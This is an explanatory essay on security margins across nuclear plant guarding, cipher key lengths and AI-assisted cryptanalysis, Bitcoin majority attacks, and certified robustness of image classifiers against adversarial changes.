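A two-minute margin is small if the times vary. If the barrier time and the response time each have a standard deviation of one minute, and vary independently, the guards will be late about 8 percent of the time. They will be late more often against attackers who can see when they are slowest. Guards also have more time to stop thieves, who must get out again with what they have stolen, than saboteurs who are willing to die and need only reach the equipment.

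A cap set by response time also depends on assumptions about the attacker's strength. Barriers that delay one team for eight minutes might delay a team with better explosives for only two, and guards who arrive in time still have to win the fight. So the calculation holds only for attackers no stronger than those assumed in the regulation.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests the whole arrangement with force-on-force exercises, in which a professional team tries to reach a plant's vital equipment and both sides use laser gear to simulate gunfire. An inspection typically includes three mock attacks over three days. In 2004 the agency began inspecting each site every three years instead of every eight.

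By November 2005, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspected 20 of the 65 sites under its new definition of the threat that plants must defend against. NRC officials said that plants had generally performed well. Four of the nine inspection reports reviewed by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified problems. At one site, mock attackers were able to simulate destroying three of the four components they targeted, because the barriers had not delayed them long enough for guards to intercept them. The owner agreed to add locks to slow intruders and to move some guards closer.

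Another site did badly in all three exercises that GAO's auditors watched. Some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area each time, and in two exercises they reached their targets, though it was unclear whether guards had "killed" them first. In those two exercises, guards left positions covering a hole in the perimeter once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat. They assumed that no more attackers would come, but a real attacking force with one more person could have used the hole. The owner reported spending $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site passed a second inspection.

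Passing an inspection is limited evidence that a plant could stop a real attack. A plant that would lose one mock attack in five has about an even chance of winning three in a row. Guards knew the inspection date eight to 12 weeks ahead, and the attacks that GAO watched usually began soon after the agreed start time. An exercise ended when the guards stopped the attackers, so a plant with a strong outer defence might never have to test its inner one. The mock attackers normally stayed within the design basis threat. The NRC had approved stronger attackers, but only for plants that volunteered after clearly winning their first two exercises.

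### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules and make them responsive to "credible risks". The agency responded in June 2026 with NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which keeps the design basis threat but would change how plants defend against it. The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the president's order.

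Plants must currently have at least ten armed responders. The proposal would remove that minimum and let owners rely partly on police or other outside responders, or entirely on them with the commission's prior approval. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC estimates that the package, which also loosens drug-testing and other rules, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry.

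NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC (2026) announcement that the changes would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security". Edwin Lyman disagrees, arguing in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that police have other duties that could delay them, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. If police in the earlier example needed 20 minutes instead of the guards' five, they would be ready at minute 21, and the barriers would have to hold 13 minutes longer just to delay the attackers until then.

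Some new reactors may not need such a fast response. The NRC expects its alternatives to suit mainly designs with built-in safety and security features. If an owner can show that the assumed attackers could not cause a release above a set radiation dose, even with no one there to stop them, the plant would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. Relying on the reactor's design instead of guards could be sound, but the owner has to show this only for attackers within the design basis threat. If the regulator has underestimated them, the plant could have no armed guards when a stronger group attacks.

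## Encryption keys: a cap on computation

A cipher's designer can add strength at almost no cost, whereas a nuclear plant's owner pays for every extra guard and can only guess how many attackers will come. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of random 0s and 1s. An eavesdropper can try one key after another until readable text comes out. The load is the number of keys the attacker tries, and the capacity is roughly the number of possible keys. Each extra bit (one more 0 or 1) in the key doubles the capacity.

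*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) observed that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. It therefore advised using the strongest encryption for everything, rather than matching the strength of a cipher to the value of the secret.

A 128-bit cipher has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tries them in any order will on average find the right one halfway through, after 1.7 × 10^38 guesses. At 10^21 guesses a second, that takes 1.7 × 10^17 seconds, or about five billion years. The chance of finding the key within a century is about 1 in 100 million. Adding one bit to the key would halve that chance and double the average wait.

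The attacker works on a private copy of the message, so nobody can cut them off after three wrong guesses the way a cash machine would. The protection depends entirely on how much computing the attacker can do.

It also depends on the attacker wanting one particular key. Suppose a trillion people each encrypt the same known block of text under their own 128-bit keys, and the attacker wants to break any one of them. The attacker can check each guess against all trillion results, so the expected number of guesses falls to about 2^88, which takes less than four days at the same speed. Designers can prevent this by mixing a fresh random value into each message or by using 256-bit keys.

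### The energy of a search

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing uses. According to a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Even if a computer erased only one bit per guess, far fewer than a real one would, searching half the keys of a 256-bit cipher would take as much energy as converting about 900 million suns entirely into energy.

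The same calculation for a 128-bit cipher gives about 5 × 10^17 joules, which humanity now uses in roughly seven hours. Landauer's limit therefore does not rule out a 128-bit search, but real chips use far more than the minimum energy. If each guess took a trillionth of a joule, the search would use as much energy as humanity does in more than 250,000 years. So the energy that real machines need protects a 128-bit key, while a 256-bit key has a limit much closer to a true physical cap.

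Even that cap has exceptions. A colder computer has a lower minimum energy use, and one that never erased anything could in principle avoid the minimum. More importantly, the limit applies to each step of the search, so it doesn't stop an attacker who finds a method with fewer steps.

### How DES ran out of margin

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, had 56-bit keys, a thin margin from the start. Blaze and colleagues cite an estimate from the time that a machine able to recover one key a day would cost about $20 million. They calculated that 61 bits would have been enough in 1975 to put such an attack just out of reach, so DES was about five bits short.

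The cap then rose without any effort by attackers, because computing power per dollar was doubling about every 18 months. Each doubling cancelled one bit of key length. The table gives the 1996 report's estimates of the average time to find a key with the technology of late 1995. The last column extends them to 128 bits by multiplying the 56-bit times by 2^72.

| Attacker's budget | 40-bit key | 56-bit key (DES) | 128-bit key |
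|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5 hours | 38 years | 2 × 10^23 years |
| $10,000 | 12 minutes | 556 days | 7 × 10^21 years |
| $300,000 | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 2 × 10^18 years |
| $10 million | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 5 × 10^16 years |
| $300 million | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 2 × 10^15 years |

The 40-bit column matters because US policy at the time generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Two French students had already broken a 40-bit key in a few days, using idle time on their school's computers.

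Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits to stop the best-funded attackers of the day. An eavesdropper can record a message and wait for better computers, so they added 14 bits to cover 20 years of progress and rounded the total up to 90. By the same rule, a 128-bit key would last until about 2075.

Officials still defended DES. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), quotes Senate testimony that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 computers over four months, and that "obviously these kinds of resources are not available to the FBI". EFF, a digital rights group, set out to refute such claims by building a machine from custom chips, and spent less than $250,000 and less than a year on it. In July 1998 the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and won a public contest in 56 hours, after covering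 about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken nearly five days.

That is about 40 times slower than the 1996 estimate for a $300,000 machine. But most of the money had gone on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. The testimony had estimated the cap from general-purpose computers, but an attacker could build something better. Whitfield Diffie, a co-author of the 1996 report, also pointed out that a vast collaboration over the internet can't be hidden, so nobody could use one to read real secrets, whereas a machine in a private room can be kept hidden.

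*Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* estimates the cap differently. It considers an attacker's power too hard to gauge directly, so it assumes that DES was strong enough for commercial use until 1982 and extrapolates from there. This method at least makes the assumption explicit, but it cannot predict an attack that does not depend on faster computers.

### An attacker with a better idea

Every figure so far holds only if the attacker can do no better than try keys. The cipher in newspaper puzzles, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, as many as an 88-bit cipher, yet a reader can solve it with a pencil by noticing which letters are most common. Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers consider it "rash" to assume there are no shortcuts, and that many would use keys at least twice as long as needed to resist exhaustive search. The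 extra length helps if a shortcut only removes part of the search, but not if it avoids the search entirely, as counting letters does.

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, traces how theorists have imagined the attacker. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted security against someone with unlimited computing power, which is possible only with a random key as long as all the messages it protects. Diffie and Martin Hellman instead assumed an attacker with limited computing power, which made short keys defensible and led to modern cryptography. No one assumed a similar limit on the attacker's ability to invent methods. Cryptographers still assume that the attacker is what Pavlovic calls an "omnipotent programmer", who will find any algorithm that can break a system.

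Pavlovic wanted to assume a limit on this second power too, and to base some security on how hard an attack is to invent. The more cautious assumption, that this power has no limit, looks wiser. A defender can estimate how many chips an attacker could buy, but has no comparable way to estimate when somebody will invent a new attack. Once a method is public, other attackers need only copy it.

Mathematicians cannot yet prove that there is no shortcut to finding a key. Finding a key belongs to a class of problems, called NP, whose answers are easy to check. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody has proved even that any problem in this class needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the input. The capacity of a cipher is therefore an estimate based on the best published attack.

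### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the best-known way to avoid an exhaustive search. They store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and this lets them solve some problems in far fewer steps.

Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum attack on an ordinary cipher, needs roughly the square root of the number of guesses a classical search needs. For a 128-bit key, that is about 2^64 steps. The steps must run in sequence, so at a microsecond each they would take about half a million years, and using 100 machines would make the search only ten times faster. A margin still works here, because doubling the key length to 256 bits brings the count back to 2^128 and cancels the whole quantum advantage.

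Longer keys do not work for the public-key systems that let strangers set up a secure connection over the internet. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve systems depend on a related problem. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, solves both efficiently on a large enough quantum computer. With simple arithmetic, doubling the length of an RSA key makes both the quantum attack and the owner's use of the key about eight times as much work, so the defender can no longer gain much security for little extra computation.

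Nobody has built such a computer, but estimates of how large it must be have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million imperfect qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million such qubits running for less than a week. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed in a 2024 draft to stop allowing RSA and elliptic-curve systems after 2035. Data that must stay secret after a quantum computer arrives needs protection sooner, since someone may be recording it now to decrypt later.

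The main replacements rest on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some of these problems, found with help from unreleased versions of its AI model Claude (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes "module" lattices efficient. Two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use module lattices.

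Neither standard is broken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who had seen the work two weeks earlier, explains that at the sizes in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure.

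The attack changed how fast security grows with lattice size. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time. To illustrate with made-up formulas, suppose two attacks each take 2^100 steps at size n = 1,024. Doubling the size raises the work to 2^200 steps if it grows exponentially, but only to 2^121 if it grows like n^(log₂ n), a typical quasi-polynomial formula. A designer who planned to answer future attacks with larger lattices would gain much less security from each increase in size.

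CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. These measures seem to protect better against an unexpected method of attack than a larger margin on a single scheme would. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to the new systems. Blaze (2026) defended the research, arguing that cryptography improves through inconvenient discoveries and that nobody can declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers.

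### What else AI weakened in 2026

Anthropic had already published attacks on several other schemes in July, most of them on "reduced-round" ciphers. A cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES, scrambles its input by repeating the same operation for several rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The table is based on Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

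| Target | Best attack before | Attack found by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version of a proposed signature scheme | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | 2^105 chosen messages | Same number of messages, 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of its 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 work | Under 2^30 messages, within hours on a desktop computer |

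HAWK, a candidate to become a NIST standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude found a hidden symmetry in its lattice. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. It reduced the computation needed to attack HAWK-256 by a factor of 67 million, a gain that would have taken 39 years at the 1996 report's rate of hardware progress. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits of security instead of the intended 128, and speculatively as little as 81. According to Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, HAWK's designers withdrew it.

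A real attacker couldn't use the AES result, because it requires the defender to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take over a thousand trillion years at a billion messages a second. It also leaves three rounds unbroken, and these provide a second kind of margin, which protects against better methods of attack as well as faster computers. But nobody knows how many rounds a future method might break.

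Aumasson, a cryptographer who designs such ciphers, is confident that AI language models won't break any established scheme. Ciphers like AES are a long, messy sequence of simple operations with no mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit, and experts have spent thousands of hours failing to break them. Aumasson finds it more significant that Claude did not find a stronger attack on AES. The HAWK and module-lattice results fit this argument, since both exploited structure. LEA fits it less well because it has little of that structure, yet breaking 13 of its rounds went from needing far too much computation to being feasible on a desktop, though the full cipher has 24 rounds.

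AI systems have also found mistakes in how designers put sound parts together. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions. One was a "commitment", a digital sealed envelope that should open to only one message but could be opened to any. Each failure was in the construction built on top of the hard problem that was supposed to guarantee security, so a larger margin on that problem would not have helped. The Chinese company MiniMax has published AI-discovered attacks on other experimental schemes, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026).

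### When an assumed lower bound falls

Two results from October 2026 show how long a shortcut can go unnoticed. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and after decades of small improvements, researchers hypothesized that no method could lower the exponent. They similarly hypothesized that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points requires about n³ steps.

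*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The exponent fell only slightly, from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2 percent of the work, even if each step took as long as before. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the work to be halved.

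Deployed ciphers, including AES, RSA, elliptic-curve and lattice schemes, rest on assumptions other than these two hypotheses. Some experimental cryptography relies on related hypotheses. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) lists several schemes from this area, including public-key encryption and key exchange.

The way the hypotheses were refuted should still worry cipher designers. The new algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method from 1982, which uses an identity published in 1981. Both had been available for more than 40 years, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other identities without success. Researchers had believed the problems were hard largely because so many people had failed to solve them faster, and a large part of the case for AES is likewise that so many people have failed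 to break it.

Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that checking whether a logical formula can be true takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Anyone can write the search for a cipher's key as such a formula, so this result seems much more relevant to cryptography. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, and one for finding an AES key is tiny by comparison.

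## Bitcoin: a cap on what an attacker will spend

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank to keep its accounts. Computers around the world keep copies of one list of payments, and they have to agree on it even if some of their owners try to cheat. Anyone can join with as much computing power as they can get. Bitcoin's security therefore depends on an attack costing more than it is worth to the attacker.

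### Counting traitors

Computer scientists first studied this problem for groups with a fixed membership. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a battle plan, although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, they proved, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. A group of n can therefore tolerate f traitors only if

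n ≥ 3f + 1

A group of ten computers can tolerate three dishonest ones if every decision needs seven votes. The seven honest computers can reach a decision on their own. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, so two contradictory decisions would need at least four computers to vote for both, and only three are dishonest. If a fourth were dishonest, the six honest computers could no longer reach seven votes on their own, and the four dishonest ones could help pass two contradictory decisions.

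This margin works well against random failures. If each computer has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, four or more of the ten will fail together about once in 500,000 trials. Thirteen computers can tolerate four failures, and five or more will fail together about once in 8 million trials.

On an open network, however, an attacker can simply add participants. Five fake ones are enough to defeat ten honest computers, because a group of 15 can tolerate only four traitors. Defeating a thousand honest computers takes 500 fakes, which one person can run as programs on a single machine. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, this attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal resources. Even with a central authority, the attack can be hard to prevent, as AI companies have found with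 fake accounts.

### Making votes cost computation

Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed in 2008 to count computation instead of participants. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, describes how this "proof of work" operates:

1. A person who wants to pay someone signs the payment with a secret key and announces it to the network.
2. Computers called miners each collect one or two thousand valid payments into a block. They add a hash of the previous block, which is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data.
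3. Each miner tries one random string after another until the hash of its own block starts with enough zeros. One block from January 2024 had 19 zeros, which a single try produces with a chance of about 1 in 75 billion trillion.
4. The first miner to succeed sends out the block and receives new bitcoins, currently 3.125, plus fees. The others can check the block almost instantly, and then start on the next.
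5. If two versions of the record conflict, miners follow the longest one, measured by the computation that went into it.

The software adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average. A miner with 1 percent of the computing power finds about 1 percent of the blocks, whether it poses as one participant or a million. The load is now the attacker's computing power, and the capacity is the honest miners' computing power.

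Waiting gives the recipient of a payment a safety margin against an attacker with less than half of the total computing power. An attacker with 10 percent who is six blocks behind the honest record has about a 2 in a million chance of ever catching up, and one with 30 percent has about a 6 in 1,000 chance. An attacker with more than half is certain to catch up eventually, however long the recipient waits.

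A majority attacker cannot steal other people's coins directly, because that would require forging signatures, but they can take back their own payments, which is called double-spending. They sell bitcoins to an exchange for dollars, and the payment enters the public record. Meanwhile, they secretly mine another version of the record in which the same coins go to an account they control. Once the exchange has handed over the dollars, they publish the secret version. It is longer, so the other miners accept it, and the attacker has both the dollars and the bitcoins.

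### Budish's inequality

Budish asks what it takes to make this unprofitable. Let N be the amount of honest computing power, c the cost of running one unit of it for the ten minutes a block takes, and p the reward for a block. Miners keep joining as long as there is a profit, so in the long run their total cost equals the reward:

N × c = p

An attacker needs A times the honest computing power, with A greater than 1, for the time it takes to mine t blocks. That costs A × t × N × c. If a successful attack is worth V, it is unprofitable only if the cost exceeds V. Putting p in place of N × c gives

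p > V / (A × t)

The prize V is a single payoff, but the network has to pay p every ten minutes to stay safe. If the prize grows a thousandfold, so must the reward. Doubling the attacker's cost means doubling the defender's spending, whereas a defender using a cipher can lengthen the key with almost no extra computation.

In Budish's main example, the attacker spreads payments over an hour and the recipients wait another hour before handing anything over. The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest computing power, or 59 percent of the total. It takes about 14 blocks on average and costs as much as 20 blocks of honest mining. An attacker with only 51 percent would pay about three times as much, because catching up would take much longer.

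In late 2026 a bitcoin cost about $59,700, according to CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026). At that price the reward is about $187,000 a block before fees, or nearly $27 million a day. The table combines this reward with Budish's estimates of the cheapest attack.

| Time spent making payments and waiting | Cost in blocks of honest mining | Cost in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | $3.7 million |
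| 1 day | 174 | $33 million |
| 1 week | 1,099 | $205 million |

To make a two-hour attack worth $1 billion unprofitable, the network would have to pay miners $50 million a block, about 270 times the present reward, or $2.6 trillion a year. The attacker's cost could also be much lower than the table shows, because the attacker collects the rewards for the blocks in the secret record. If Bitcoin's price holds and the attacker's computers are as efficient as everyone else's, those rewards could cover the whole cost.

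### Why has nobody done it?

Exchanges handle far more than $3.7 million, yet Budish knew of no majority attack on Bitcoin by 2024. The best explanation is probably that Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for almost anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's chips would lose their value too. Budish assumes that hardware makes up 40 percent of mining costs, and that its owners need about 0.0008 percent of its value per block to cover interest and depreciation. On those assumptions, the network's hardware would be worth about $9.3 billion at Bitcoin's late-2026 price. An outside attacker would have to buy at least that much hardware, and could lose 2,500 times the cost of the two-hour attack.

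This protection works only if Bitcoin crashes, but a crash may be what the attacker wants. In April 2024 traders held about $24 billion of Bitcoin futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. No single attacker could capture all of that by betting on a fall, but the total is more than the hardware is worth. A hostile government might not need to profit. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) argues that a well-funded state could afford to attack.

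Exchanges can also wait longer before releasing money. Waiting a week instead of two hours makes the attack about 55 times as expensive, as the table shows. A week's wait may suit large, occasional transfers, but few people would accept it for an ordinary payment. Even with that wait, Budish calculates that deterring a $10 billion attack would take $478 billion a year in rewards.

A third reply is that Bitcoin's users would agree to discard the attacker's version of the record. They could also change the hash function so that the attacker's chips became useless for mining. But the honest miners' chips would become useless too, and until new specialised chips appeared, the next attacker would have no such hardware to lose. Either response would also require users to trust whoever organised it, which Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary.

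Transactions are easier to reverse on a blockchain that a few people control. In August 2026 an attacker manipulated a lending platform on Cronos, a blockchain with close ties to the exchange Crypto.com. Daodu (2026) reports in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that the computers that approve Cronos's blocks discarded 11,000 blocks to undo the exploit, which involved $74 million. This was not a majority attack. White explains in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that halting the chain was relatively easy because Crypto.com controls many of those computers. The attacker had already moved about $6 million elsewhere before the halt.

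Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, tries to make attackers lose their investment without a crash. Since 2022 its participants have voted with coins they lock up, and a block becomes final when the owners of two-thirds of those coins sign it. Two conflicting blocks can therefore both become final only if the owners of at least a third of the coins sign both. Their double signatures prove that they cheated, and the software can destroy their coins. According to Budish, this can work on a reliable network against attackers with less than two-thirds of the locked coins. Larger attackers can withdraw their coins before the penalty takes effect.

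### Attacks on smaller currencies

Majority attacks have succeeded against currencies that split off from Bitcoin and Ethereum. Budish lists the cases below and two attacks on Bitcoin SV in 2021 whose losses are unknown.

| Currency | Date | Amount stolen | Longest stretch of record replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $18.6 million | 22 blocks, almost 4 hours |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 blocks, 30 minutes |
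| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | $72,000 | 16 blocks, under 3 hours |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 blocks, 13 hours |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 blocks, 15 hours |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | Unknown | 7,000 blocks, about a day |

Budish's first equation gives a rough estimate of the 2018 attack's cost. Bitcoin Gold paid miners 12.5 coins per block, a reward then worth about $730 in total, so 22 blocks of honest mining cost about $16,000. The thief would have had to spend somewhat more than that, and perhaps make several attempts, but the computing probably cost a tiny fraction of the $18.6 million.

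These attackers also did not have to sacrifice their hardware. Miners of Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic could use graphics cards, which have many other uses. Bitcoin SV uses the same specialised chips as Bitcoin, so an attacker who wrecked it could go back to mining Bitcoin the next day. Zawy (2025) concludes in *Qubic attack on Monero* that proof of work is secure only if the hardware cannot earn a significant profit elsewhere.

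### Renting, borrowing and stealing a majority

An attacker who needs computing power for only a few hours would prefer to rent it. *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019) put the rental cost of attacking Bitcoin at $486,000 an hour, though probably nobody could have found that much power for rent. A modest share of the machines that mine a larger currency may be enough to attack a small one.

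An attacker can also recruit a currency's existing miners. An outsider has to bring more computing power than all the honest miners have, whereas an insider needs only half of what is already there, as Gans and Halaburda (2023) explain in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*. In 2025 Qubic, a rival blockchain network, tried this on Monero, a privacy-focused currency that people can mine on ordinary processors. Qubic offered miners triple the usual profits, according to Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?*, and in August it announced a "51% takeover".

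Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, found that Qubic never held a lasting majority of Monero's computing power. Its share averaged 23 percent, and it approached or briefly passed 50 percent in some hours but never over a whole day. Qubic also tried selfish mining, holding back new blocks so that other miners would waste effort on an outdated record. Because its blocks tended to reach other miners late, the standard version of this tactic would have been profitable only with more than a third of the computing power. Qubic averaged 28 percent while mining selfishly, and over the campaign it earned 4 percent less than it would have by mining honestly.

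The campaign still disrupted Monero, at one point replacing six blocks at once. Barbosa reports in *Monero Goes 36 Hours Safe After Qubic Selfish Mining Attacks* that experts then advised waiting for at least ten blocks before trusting a payment. Traders Union's *Qubic hacks Monero* cites an estimate that the attack cost $75 million a day. This seems far too high, because all of Monero's miners earned only about $100,000 to $150,000 a day at the prices of the time.

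Qubic may have been seeking publicity, which does not appear in Monero's payment records and would be hard for a defender to value. If so, it was a poor investment by one measure, the price of Qubic's token, which fell 43 percent between the start of August and mid-October while Monero's fell 1 percent.

A majority can be very cheap if the attacker needs it only for a moment. In April 2022 an attacker took out a very short loan to buy most of the voting tokens of Beanstalk Farms, a cryptocurrency project, and used them to approve a transfer of the project's $182 million in funds to accounts they controlled.

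Budish's inequality assumes that attackers pay for their computing power, but someone who steals it avoids both the running costs and the loss if the chips become worthless. In November 2026, attackers reportedly redirected about 64,000 Bitcoin mining machines through the software that managed them (Smith 2026, *64,000 Bitcoin Miners Redirected to OCEAN, but No Block Found*). CoinLab reports that on 20 November another attacker forged a network route and diverted computing power from more than 1,000 mining sites for 6 to 49 minutes. Neither theft came close to a majority of the network's computing power. The 64,000 machines are about 3 percent of the 2.3 million that Budish estimated would match the whole network in 2023.

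## Certified AI models: caps on altered pixels and poisoned documents

For some AI models, researchers can prove that no attack up to a stated size will succeed, whereas nobody can prove how strong a cipher is. Such a proof, called a certificate, gives a guaranteed minimum for the capacity, C. For an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, the load is the size of the change to the picture. For training data, the load is the number of examples an attacker adds or removes. A certificate does not give the cap, L_max, so its usefulness depends on what limits the attacker.

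### Changes too small to see

A change too small for anyone to notice can make many image classifiers mislabel a picture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, describes a decade in which researchers kept proposing defences that worked against known attacks and then failed against better ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 defences that proved weaker than their inventors had reported. A certificate, by contrast, covers every attack up to a stated size, including those nobody has invented yet.

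The size of a change to an image is usually measured by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares, and taking the square root. Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), so a change of size 1 could take a single value from 0 to 1 or alter 1,000 values by about 0.03 each.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get a certificate from any classifier. The method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If there are two possible labels and a noisy copy gets the winning one with probability p, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

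R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a bell curve, 99 percent of outcomes fall below a point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. An attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the size of the change. At worst, the copies with the wrong label all lie behind a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. If 1 percent of the copies start behind the boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, a distance of 1.16. The wrong label wins a majority only when the centre crosses the boundary. With more than two labels, the formula also uses the runner-up's probability, p₂: R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

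Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it from a sample, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also means that a larger margin takes much more computation. If σ is 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives an R of about 1.23. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation, and even if they all agree, R rises only to about 1.91.

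More noise also increases R but makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers were correct and certified for 49 percent of pictures at size 0.5, 37 percent at size 1 and 12 percent at size 3.

### A sticker is a large change

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on an object, and it covers 50 by 50 pixels of the picture. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the sticker changes 7,500 values. If each changes by 0.5, the size of the change is

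√(7,500 × 0.5²) ≈ 43

This is 37 times the certified radius of 1.16, although the sticker covers only 5 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. To certify against it with p = 0.99, the defender would need a σ of nearly 19, or nearly 19 times the whole range from dark to bright. That much noise would leave nothing recognisable. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over the same picture would alter each value by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels.

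Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who must keep their changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Pirates who stream a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. Spammers make their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to, and malware writers can change anything as long as the program still works.

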